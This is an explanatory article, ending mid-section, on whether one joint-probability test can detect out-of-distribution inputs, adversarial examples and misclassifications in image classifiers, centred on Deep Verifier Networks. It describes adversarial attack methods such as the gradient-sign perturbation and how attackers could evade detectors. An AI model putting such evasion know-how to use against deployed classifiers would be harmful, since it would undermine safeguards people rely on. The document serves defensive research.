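# Out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial examples and misclassifications: can one probability test catch all three?

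## Three ways a classifier's prediction goes wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Most classifiers today are neural networks. To train one, a developer collects many examples (x, y), where x is an input and y its correct label, and adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The method relies on future inputs coming from the same source as the examples.

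A trained network returns a label for any image of the right size, and that label can be wrong for different reasons. The input may be unlike anything in the training data, somebody may have altered it to fool the network, or the network may misclassify an ordinary image. Researchers have mostly built separate detectors for these cases. *Deep Verifier Networks* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes treating all three as one event, in which the input and the predicted label are improbable together under the distribution that produced the training data. Whether one such test can replace three depends partly on the probabilities themselves and partly on how well anybody can estimate them.

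### Four probabilities

The distribution behind the training data determines four quantities:

- the marginal density p(x), which is how probable an input is, whatever its label;
- the joint density p(x, y), which is how probable an input and a label are together;
- the class-conditional likelihood p(x|y), which is how probable an input is among inputs of class y;
- the posterior p(y|x), which is the probability of a label given the input.

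If p(y) is the frequency of class y, then p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x). Dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

At a hypothetical animal shelter, 70% of arrivals are dogs and 30% are cats, and 10% of the dogs and 80% of the cats weigh under five kilograms. If x is "weighs under five kilograms", the class-conditional likelihoods are 0.10 for dogs and 0.80 for cats. Multiplying these by the class frequencies gives joint probabilities of 0.07 and 0.24, which add up to a marginal probability of 0.31 for x. The posterior for "cat" is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%, even though only 30% of arrivals are cats.

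We can't estimate p(x) for images by counting, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers and p(x) is a density over a space with that many dimensions. An ordinary classifier avoids this problem by estimating only the posterior.

### The three failures

Most experiments on these failures use a few public image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, which are colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes such as airplane, deer and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The usual version of ImageNet covers 1,000 classes of objects.

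An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Che and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 network that received the logo of AAAI, an artificial-intelligence association, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The network labelled it a plane with high confidence, though none of its ten classes fits a logo. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call this a semantic shift and give the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that receives an airplane. They contrast it with covariate shift, where the picture changes in style or quality but the label stays valid, as with a cartoon of a cat. A good classifier may still label the cartoon correctly, so an OOD input is a reason to doubt the prediction but doesn't always lead to an error. Experiments typically create the shift by training on one dataset,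 such as CIFAR-10, and testing on another, such as images of house numbers.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes can be enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change is invisible, but they all push the total the same way, so with n pixels and weights of average size m, the total moves by εmn. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the pixels in place of the weights, and adds ε · sign(∇ₓJ) to the image.

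GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, changed its label for one ImageNet photograph when the pixel values were altered by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a larger change that still left the digits legible. It raised the error rate of a simple classifier that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

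A misclassification is a wrong label on an unaltered input from the training distribution. Some misclassifications happen because the input is ambiguous, meaning that no label has a posterior probability of one even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly. CIFAR-10 pictures, for example, are so small that a deer can pass for a horse. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, about 51 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images. Singh and Pakrashi (2026) report in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* that the raters were unanimous on only 35.7% of the images, and that split votes fell on related pairs such as deer and horse or cat and dog. Unanimity is a strict standard, though, because a single stray vote in 51 breaks it. Eight neural networks all agreed with each other on 5,044 images where the raters split, and they were wrong on only 8 of them.

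An avoidable error is a wrong label for an input whose true label is clear. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few of that year's leading ImageNet models. Nearly half turned out not to be mistakes, while 40% were obviously wrong to the human reviewers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed no object from any class. A published error rate therefore mixes the network's errors with the annotators'.

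The division matters because the remedies differ. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use the term Bayes noise for the loss that ambiguous inputs cause, and approximation error for the loss from a network that falls short of the best possible rule. A larger or better-trained network reduces approximation error, but even a perfect classifier can only guess or decline to answer when a picture is truly ambiguous.

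### Rejecting a prediction

Rabanser and Papernot trace the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer to Chow in 1957. The developer adds a confidence score and a threshold to the classifier. If the score for an input reaches the threshold, the system outputs the predicted label. Otherwise it abstains, perhaps passing the case to a person. The score and threshold form a verification criterion. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and with a good score it also lowers the error rate among the answers. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the idea to deep networks, with a procedure that picks the threshold to guarantee a bound on that error rate.

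For such a score, only the ranking of the inputs matters. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time. A score that ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one would allow 90% coverage with no errors. At 95% coverage, accuracy would fall to 0.90 / 0.95, or 94.7%. Real scores do worse, and on ambiguous inputs they must, because the image doesn't determine the label.

Researchers usually report two numbers for a score. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a random good input above a random bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and no threshold is needed. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of bad inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of good inputs pass, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) was an early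 paper to use this measure, and its method cut the rate for OOD images from 34.7% to 4.3%. Che and colleagues also set their threshold at the 95% mark. This requires only ordinary validation data, which is useful because nobody has samples of the OOD inputs that will appear after deployment.

The same score can look good on one of the two measures and poor on the other. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested how well the confidence of VGG16, a 16-layer network, detects its own misclassifications on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was a respectable 0.87, but 65% of the wrong predictions still passed at the 95% threshold.

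### The classifier's own confidence

The network already produces that confidence when it classifies an input. Its last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which yields positive numbers that add up to one. The largest, called the maximum softmax probability, belongs to the predicted label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested it as a detector of both misclassifications and OOD inputs, and later work starts from those results. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showed that a model of p(y|x) can be useful for the task without a model of p(x).

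Their results for misclassifications were these:

| Test set | Error rate | Mean confidence in wrong labels | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

The score is badly off as a probability. The MNIST network's average confidence was 86% on its wrong answers, 91% on random noise, and 92% on typeface characters from a different dataset. The score is much better for ranking predictions, because correct ones tend to score even higher. But errors on MNIST are so rare that a high AUROC is less useful than it seems. In a test set of 10,000, a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions rejects about 490 correct ones, while the network makes only 169 errors in total. Most of the rejected predictions would therefore be correct even if the threshold caught every error.

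The exponential is one reason for the inflated values. With ten classes, a logit 5 higher than nine equal others already produces a probability of 94%. Softmax also divides probability only among the classes it has. A cat-or-dog network shown an airplane must split 100% between "cat" and "dog", and if the airplane shares a feature that separates the two, one of them gets nearly all of it. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the origin of the input are different quantities. An ambiguous photograph from the training distribution gets a low score, while a photograph from outside it can get a high one. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, they found that confidence scores of this family let through more than 60% of OOD images on average at the 95% threshold.

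Correcting the probabilities does not necessarily help. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) proves that the maximum softmax probability is the best possible rejection score if it equals the true chance of a correct prediction for each individual input. Ordinary calibration only requires the two to match on average, so that 80% of all predictions with 80% confidence are right. Rabanser and Papernot point out that the usual corrections, such as dividing all logits by a constant, rarely change how the inputs are ranked. The score also does not follow human doubt very closely. For the networks that Singh and Pakrashi tested on CIFAR-10H, its correlation with disagreement among the raters was only 0.24 to 0.35 in magnitude.

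Softmax confidence remains the standard score despite its lapses. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which more elaborate scores rarely beat it at finding misclassifications. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) attribute its lapses to what they call a blind spot. Their network represents an image as 768 numbers before the final layer, and around any image, a small movement in 767 of the 768 directions leaves the softmax score practically unchanged. But this is true of any single smooth score computed from 768 numbers. The argument allows that a second score could help but doesn't show which one to add, and Shin and Kim settle that by experiment.

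Deliberate attacks are a worse problem, because some of them make the classifier confident in the wrong label. Capelli and colleagues ran four standard attacks on their CIFAR-100 network. Two of them, in the settings used, stopped once the wrong label was barely ahead, and softmax confidence detected the altered images with an AUROC of 0.96. The other two kept raising the wrong label's probability, and the AUROC fell to 0.51 and 0.50, about the same as guessing. An attacker who knows that the detector uses confidence will choose an attack of the second kind.

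A fair test of any detector of adversarial examples needs an attacker who knows how the detector works and searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Success against fixed attacks designed without knowledge of the detector is weak evidence that it would withstand such an attacker. Feature Squeezing, which compares the network's outputs before and after filtering the image, reached an AUROC of at least 0.89 on all four attacks against VGG16. But Capelli and colleagues say one weakness of such filter-based detectors is that attackers can devise ways around them.

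### Models that estimate densities

A score based on p(x) or p(x|y) requires a generative model, which an ordinary classifier does not contain. Generative models are networks that learn the distribution of the data and can produce new examples from it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes generative models that compute a likelihood exactly from those that only bound or approximate it.

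Autoregressive models compute the exact probability they assign to an image. They treat the image as a sequence of values, predict each value from the ones before it, and multiply the probabilities. Normalizing flows also compute an exact density. They learn an invertible transformation between images and simple random noise. The density of an image is the density of the matching noise, corrected for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space at that point.

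A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a few hidden variables, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. It gives a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood. The bound is looser when the encoder does poorly on an image, so a low value can result from a poor encoding as well as an improbable image. Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise, and their standard training objective is also a bound on the log-likelihood.

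Any of these models can estimate p(x|y) in place of p(x) if the developer supplies the label as an extra input during training.

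## Low marginal density and low joint density

An ordinary photograph of a deer can have a high marginal density, p(x), but a very low joint density with the label "truck". Che and colleagues base their proposal on this difference. In their account, an OOD input has a low p(x), while an adversarial example has a high p(x), "especially if a small amount of noise is allowed", and is unlikely only in combination with its predicted label.

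Suppose someone alters a deer photograph so slightly that nobody would notice, and a network then labels it a truck. The picture still looks like a real deer photograph and nothing like the trucks in the training data. Che and colleagues conclude that showing such a picture doesn't belong among the trucks is much easier than showing it doesn't belong in the dataset at all.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) make a similar argument in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* about a cat picture that a classifier has been fooled into labelling "dog". They say that if the density comes from a perfect generative model, either the picture is ambiguous or its joint density with "dog" is far below normal.

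### What each failure does to the joint density

Write ŷ for the predicted label. Since p(x, ŷ) = p(x) p(ŷ|x), taking logarithms gives

log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ|x).

The second term contains the true posterior, not the classifier's softmax estimate of it. A network that misclassifies an input may assign 99% probability to a label whose true posterior is close to zero.

An OOD input lowers the first term, p(x). The second term, the posterior p(y|x), helps little there because it can take any value where p(x) is tiny, including a value near one. An adversarial example lowers the posterior and, if Che and colleagues are right, leaves p(x) unchanged. An avoidable error does the same without an attacker, since the joint density doesn't depend on how the wrong label came about.

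Ambiguity, by contrast, lowers the joint density only slightly, even when it causes an error that the best classifier would also make. If the classifier always picks the most probable of C labels, the posterior of that label is at least 1/C, so the second term, log p(y|x), cannot fall below −log C. With ten classes, that limit is about −2.3 nats (units of natural-log probability). The first term, log p(x), has no lower limit.

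A threshold on the joint density applies to the sum of the two terms, so a high value of one can compensate for a low value of the other.

### An example with two classes

Let the input be a single number x, and let two classes be equally frequent. Values from the left and right classes follow bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The joint density of x and a label is half the height of that label's curve at x. A bell curve has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, and the joint density at that distance is 0.0292. A test that accepts pairs with a joint density above 0.0292 therefore passes 95% of correctly labelled pairs. It accepts the label "left" for x between −3.46 and 0.46, and "right" for x between −0.46 and 3.46.

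In each of these four cases the classifier has answered "right":

| Input | Marginal density | True posterior of "right" | Joint density | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, x = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 | accepts |
| OOD, x = 8 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | almost 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | rejects |
| Fooled, x = −1.5 | 0.20 | 0.011 | 0.0022 | rejects |
| Ambiguous, x = 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.065 | accepts |

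The log threshold for the joint density is −3.5. The OOD input scores −22.7, all of it from the marginal density. The fooled input scores −6.1, with −1.6 from the marginal density and −4.5 from the posterior. A test of the marginal density alone, set to pass 95% of inputs, has a threshold of 0.052 and easily accepts the fooled input. A test of the posterior alone accepts the OOD input, because the formula makes "right" practically certain at x = 8. Only the joint test rejects both inputs, which illustrates the case for Che and colleagues' proposal.

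The ambiguous input, x = 0, passes with more than twice the required density, although its label is wrong half the time. Rejecting it requires a separate check on the posterior. The test also accepts either label for every other input between −0.46 and 0.46, a range that contains 12% of all inputs. At x = −0.4, the label "right" is wrong 77% of the time, but the test accepts it with a joint density of 0.033. An attacker who knew the test would aim for inputs in this range.

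The best possible classifier here answers "left" below zero and "right" above it, and errs on 6.7% of inputs. Practically all of those errors pass the joint test. The test rejects 2.5% of this classifier's predictions, and nearly all of those are correct, because the inputs are far out in the tails, where the label is obvious. So even with exact densities, the joint test catches avoidable errors but not the ones the best classifier makes. The example is also easier for the test because it has only one dimension. With 3,000 dimensions, ordinary variation in log p(x) can hide the second term.

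### Thin surfaces and blurred ones

In the example, the adversarial input had a high marginal density by assumption. Whether real attacks leave p(x) high depends partly on how one defines p(x).

Many researchers assume that natural images lie on or near a surface (a "manifold") with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and the ones that look like photographs vary in comparatively few ways, such as pose or lighting. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma assume a separate low-dimensional surface for each class. If the data lie exactly on such a surface, a picture that is even slightly off it has zero density. An attacker who changes thousands of pixel values by small amounts will almost certainly leave the surface, and every adversarial example would then be an OOD input. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma use the term "off-manifold" conjecture for the idea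 that adversarial examples are far from the surface.

But real photographs contain noise. *MAD* (Elbrächter, Alberti and Santacesaria, 2025), a paper on removing noise from the output of diffusion models, describes noise as small variation in directions off the surface. This variation gives the surface some thickness, so a picture slightly off it has a positive density.

A rough calculation suggests that noise would have to be much larger than an attack's change to each value to make an adversarial example look ordinary. Suppose that clean CIFAR-10 images lie exactly on a surface that is nearly flat at small scales, and that we add independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of their 3,072 values. At a distance r from the surface, the density of the noisy images is lower than on the surface by a factor of exp(−r²/2σ²). An attack that shifts every value by ε, mostly in directions that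 lead off the surface, moves an image about ε√3072 away from it. If σ equals ε, the log-density there is about 3072/2 = 1,536 nats lower than on the surface.

Typical noisy photographs are as far from the surface as the altered picture and also lose 1,536 nats, so the altered picture is ordinary among them, though it is improbable compared with clean photographs. With half as much noise, the noisy photographs still lose 1,536 nats while the altered picture loses 6,144, so the two are easy to tell apart. Che and colleagues' premise therefore holds if the training images are about as noisy as the attack is strong, or if one deliberately blurs the density to that extent.

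### Measured densities of altered images

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured the likelihoods directly. Their hypothesis was the opposite of Che and colleagues' premise. They argued that attacks succeed by pushing images into improbable regions where the classifier has had no training, much like showing house numbers to a network trained on handwritten digits.

Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then altered test images with random noise and with four attacks on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. No pixel value changed by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The altered images typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than the clean ones. The researchers also ranked each image's likelihood among those of the training images. Clean test images were spread almost evenly over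 the ranks, as they should be if the model generalises well, but altered images were not. The difference was clearest for the attacks that made larger changes, but it was also significant for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for very small changes.

This is good evidence that standard attacks lower the density of an image, but weaker evidence that they work because of low density. Random noise of the same maximum size also lowered the likelihood, yet the ResNet still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of the clean ones. The strongest attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. PixelCNN seems to have detected the disturbance to the pixels, whether or not that disturbance fooled the ResNet.

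Song and colleagues also note that changes are hard to detect with PixelCNN if they raise an image's likelihood rather than lower it. They tried attacking their whole system, including the PixelCNN, but the attack failed because the gradients shrank to almost nothing on their way through such a deep network. A better-designed attack might still succeed.

Another part of the same work supports Che and colleagues. The PixelDefend method searches for a more probable image near its input, changing each value by at most 16 steps, and passes that image to the classifier. On CIFAR-10 this raised the ResNet's accuracy under the strongest of the tested attacks from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. After this search, images altered by DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner were barely distinguishable from clean ones. So a high-density image lay close to the low-density one,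 which is one reasonable reading of the remark about allowing a small amount of noise.

### Errors on the surface itself

Measurements like these depend on a learned model of p(x), which may be wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by using artificial data whose density they knew exactly. They drew points uniformly from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and labelled each point by its sphere.

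A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million more. A search using repeated gradient steps still found errors. After every step, the point was rescaled to its original radius. This kept the point on its sphere, so its true label and density never changed. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error the search found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

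This can happen because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. Suppose a classifier's errors fill a cap around one pole that contains 1% of the sphere's points. In 500 dimensions, the edge of the cap is only 2.33/√500, or 0.10, from the equator. No other set of the same size keeps errors farther from the rest of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound of this form for every classifier of the spheres, whatever its architecture. They inferred that adversarial examples are not special on this dataset and that there is no hope of finding a feature that identifies them.

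*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the geometric argument to targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. The extra distortion that targeting requires becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows. The result assumes that the density of a class stays below a fixed bound as dimensions are added. That assumption fails for data on a thin surface, where the density over pixel space has no bound, so the theorem doesn't prove the result for photographs.

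Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that their geometric explanation applied fully to real images. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images and was on average 6.6 units from a random image. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors 1.3 units away, so geometry alone didn't force them to be that close.

The spheres refute the claim that adversarial examples must have low marginal density. Even with exact densities, a marginal test would miss every error that Gilmer and colleagues found. But a joint test with exact densities would catch them all, because no point of radius 1 belongs to the outer class, so the true joint density of such a point with the label "outer" is zero. The difficulty is learning a joint density that is right in a region so small that none of 20 million random points landed in it.

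### When a wrong label comes with a higher density

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) object to the inference from the spheres for a related reason in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. An attack that leaves the true density unchanged can still change the density a learned model assigns. Whether the detector catches the attack depends on how the generative classifier errs. If it errs because its likelihood for the correct class has dropped, while its likelihoods for the other classes have not risen, the total likelihood falls below the threshold and the detector rejects the input.

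The joint test does not need Che and colleagues' premise. If an attack moves an image off the surface, log p(x) falls along with log p(ŷ|x), and the prediction is easier to reject. The test can fail only when log p(x) rises by more than log p(ŷ|x) falls. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case where this happens to show that even a nearly perfect generative classifier offers no guarantee.

Almost all of their class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, with a small share inside the ball. Almost all of class 1 lies in a distant shell between radii 2 and 3, with a much smaller share inside the same ball. A point in the ball is therefore nearly always of class 0. The learned model matches class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the thin shell together. In high dimensions nearly all of that volume is in the shell, so the model is very close to the truth.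 But it assigns class 0 almost no probability inside the ball, so it predicts class 1 there. An attacker can take a point from the thin shell, where nearly half of all data lie, and move it slightly inwards into the ball. The model then gives it the wrong label and a higher likelihood than before.

For example, in 500 dimensions, a shell 0.1 thick contains all but about 2 parts in 10²¹ of the combined volume of the ball and shell. If a thousandth of class 0 and a millionth of class 1 lie inside the ball, class 0 is a thousand times as likely as class 1 there, yet the model gives class 1 a probability close to 1.

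The joint test would fail here even with a perfect model. The ball is so small that even a thousandth of a class's probability mass makes it very dense. Moving a point inwards raises the true log p(x) by about 41 nats, while the wrong label lowers the joint log density by only 6.9 nats. The fooled pair therefore has a joint density roughly 10¹⁴ times that of an ordinary, correctly labelled point in the shell. The error would be obvious from the true posterior alone, but adding log p(x) hides it.

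The construction is artificial, and we can't infer from it how often natural images behave this way. But it shows that accurate densities are insufficient if p(x) varies enough from place to place.

### The density hidden in a classifier

Other studies measure a density already present in an ordinary classifier. If f_y(x) is the logit of label y, one can define a joint density proportional to exp(f_y(x)). Summing it over the labels gives a marginal density, and dividing the joint by the marginal gives the classifier's usual softmax posterior. The literature works with energies, which are negative log-densities up to a constant, so low energy means high density.

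For the true label y, the training loss is −log p(y|x), which equals log p(x) − log p(x, y). An untargeted attack is designed to raise this loss, with any wrong label counting as success. It can do so by lowering the joint density with the true label, raising the marginal density, or both. A targeted attack is designed to lower the loss for a chosen label, so it tends to raise the joint density with that label and lower the marginal density.

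*Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (Beadini and Masi, 2023) found that images altered by untargeted attacks were very likely under the classifier's hidden density. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) compared a range of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. An untargeted attack of repeated gradient steps made images look much more probable than natural ones, while a targeted attack made them look less probable. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the gap between logits, left the marginal density roughly unchanged. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ImageNet and more attacks, and again found that the direction of the shift depended on the attack.

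In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret their measurements the opposite way, arguing that adversarial changes almost surely push images off the surface and into low-density areas. On CIFAR-10, the average energy gap between a clean image and its adversarial version was 10.18 for a standard classifier, 5.93 for one also trained as a generative model, and only 1.46 for one trained on adversarial examples.

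Much of this disagreement is about which energy to measure. Jiang and colleagues plot the joint energy of an image and a label. If that label is the true one, a successful attack will usually raise the energy, whatever happens to p(x). Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, attacked a network using only this energy and reduced its accuracy from 94% to 0.11%, practically the same result as with the ordinary attack.

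A verifier, however, has to use the predicted label because the true one is unavailable. The classifier's log-marginal density exceeds its log-joint density for the predicted label by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.3 nats for CIFAR-10. So when an untargeted attack sharply raises the hidden marginal density, it also sharply raises the hidden joint density with the wrong label. A joint test built from the fooled classifier's logits would therefore accept the images that fooled it most.

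None of these energies is a reliable estimate of the true p(x). Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits can change the marginal density they imply by any amount, but it leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Ordinary training therefore doesn't constrain that density to be correct. Zhu and colleagues saw a sign of this when they trained a network on adversarial examples. Each update consistently lowered the energy of those examples with their true labels, but the change in their marginal energy fluctuated around zero. Mirza and colleagues (2024) state that "more likely" means likely under the classifier's own density, and they accept that such attacks move images off the true data surface.

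*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures distances rather than densities. For many networks, it compares the distance to the region that the network classifies as "truck" from random noise and from photographs of other things. The two distances were strongly correlated across networks, and the photographs were only slightly closer. If the "truck" region contained only pictures resembling trucks, one would expect the photographs to be much closer than the noise. The small difference fits the view that an altered deer photograph enters a region that has little to do with real trucks, where its joint density with "truck" would be very low.

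The evidence suggests that standard attacks on photographs lower p(x) moderately, and that a high-density image lies close by. This is a weaker claim than Che and colleagues' premise, but it doesn't undermine their test. An attacker who deliberately looks for high-density inputs could.

### Predictions that fit the scheme badly

A joint test also rejects correct predictions on unusual inputs. In the two-class example, an input at x = 4 with the label "right" has a joint density of 0.009, well below the threshold, even though the label has a more than 99.999% chance of being correct. Song and colleagues' experiment gives a more realistic example, in which a VGG network labelled 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without noise and 80% with random noise of up to 16 brightness steps. A strict likelihood test would have rejected many of the correct answers on the noisy images.

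Song and colleagues defend such strictness with the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a classifier can't make reliable predictions for anything outside the training distribution. This is sensible if an attacker may be involved, but a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a cartoon cat would have to give up a correct answer. A better density estimate wouldn't help, because a distribution that contains only photographs doesn't determine which label a cartoon should get. The cartoon and a company logo both have a low p(x), and we need outside knowledge to recognize that the cartoon is still a cat.

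The reverse case is a change that alters the true label but not the prediction. For example, closing the gaps in a handwritten 3 can turn it into an 8, but the network might still classify it as a 3. The usual definition of an adversarial example doesn't cover this case, because it requires the true label to stay the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) demonstrates it on the two spheres with a classifier that uses only some of the coordinates. The attacker keeps those coordinates fixed and changes the others until the point moves from the inner sphere to the outer one.

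Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of only about 10⁻¹⁴. An attacker could move a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one by multiplying the ignored coordinates by about 1.45. The point would move by 0.36, only slightly more than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres, and the classifier would still label it "inner".

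The new point has a normal marginal density, so a marginal test accepts it. Its true joint density with "inner" is zero, so an exact joint test rejects it. But a score computed only from the coordinates that the classifier uses would not change, so the verifier needs a model of the whole input.

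## Checking the input against the predicted label: deep verifier networks

Che and colleagues use a model of this kind, a generative network separate from the classifier that scores the whole image together with its label. They call it a deep verifier network, and published it as a preprint in 2019 and at the AAAI conference in 2021. It works in four steps:

1. Train a generative model of p(x|y) on labelled data, using the correct labels.
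2. For a new input x, take the label ŷ that the classifier predicts.
3. Put ŷ in the place of y and estimate log p(x|ŷ).
4. Accept the prediction if the estimate reaches a threshold δ, and reject it otherwise.

The threshold δ is the value that lets 95% of ordinary validation images pass. The verifier is trained separately from the classifier, so adding it doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, and a developer can change the classifier without retraining the verifier. Che and colleagues also argue that p(x|y) is easier to learn than p(x), because images of one class vary less than images of all classes.

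### Class-conditional likelihood or joint density

The stated goal is to check whether the pair (x, ŷ) is consistent with the joint distribution, but the rule applies its threshold to p(x|ŷ). The joint density is p(x|ŷ) multiplied by p(ŷ), the frequency of the class. In CIFAR-10 all classes are equally frequent, so both scores rank the predictions identically. With unequal classes they can disagree badly. Suppose the two classes follow the bell curves from before, centred on −1.5 and 1.5, but the class "right" makes up only 1% of the data. A threshold of 0.058 on p(x|y) passes 95% of correctly labelled inputs from each class. A joint test that passes 95% of all correctly labelled pairs has a threshold of 0.048. But the joint density of "right" never exceeds 0.004, so the joint test rejects every prediction of "right". It does so even at x = 3, where that label is correct 98.8% of the time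 and the likelihood test accepts it.

The likelihood test has the opposite fault. If a poor classifier labels x = 0 as "right", the label is wrong 99% of the time. The likelihood test still accepts it because x = 0 isn't unusual for a member of the "right" class, whereas the joint test rejects it.

If the rare class is a disease, a verifier that never accepts a positive diagnosis is useless, so p(x|y) is the better choice. For photographs the difference will often be small, because a frequency ratio of 99 to 1 amounts to only 4.6 nats, while the log-likelihood can vary by tens or hundreds of nats between ordinary pictures.

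### Making the decoder use the label

The generative model is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a distribution q(z|x) over codes z, each of which is a list of 128 numbers. Its decoder takes a code and a label and returns a distribution p(x|z, y) over images. Training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood,

log p(x|y) ≥ E[log p(x|z, y)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

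where E is an average over codes from the encoder. The first term is high if the decoder reproduces the image well. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard Gaussian, p(z).

This bound does not force the decoder to use y. A code of 128 numbers can record that a picture shows a deer, along with the animal's pose and colour, so the decoder can redraw the deer from the code alone. A model whose decoder ignores y estimates p(x), so it would give an altered deer photograph the same score with the label "truck" as with "deer".

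To prevent this, Che and colleagues penalise the mutual information between the code z and the label y, which measures how much information the code gives about the label and is zero if the two are independent. The code can then keep the pose and the background, but the decoder has to get the class from y.

Mutual information is hard to compute, so they estimate it with another network, T. This network receives pairs of a code and a label, some of them genuine and some with a label drawn at random. With s(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), the estimate is

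Î(z, y) = −E_genuine[s(−T)] − E_random[s(T)].

It is close to 0 if T can always tell genuine pairs from random ones. If code and label are independent, T can do no better than output 0 every time, and the estimate is −2 log 2, or about −1.39. Training adjusts T to raise Î and the encoder to lower it. The full loss is

L = −E[log p(x|z, y)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + λÎ(z, y),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. (One of the two formulas for this loss in the paper has a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward codes that reveal the label. The text and the other formula show that this is a slip.) A low Î doesn't prove independence, since the code may carry information about the label that T failed to find.

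The encoder doesn't receive the label, because ŷ may be wrong at test time and Che and colleagues didn't want a wrong label to distort the code.

### Scoring an image with 100 codes

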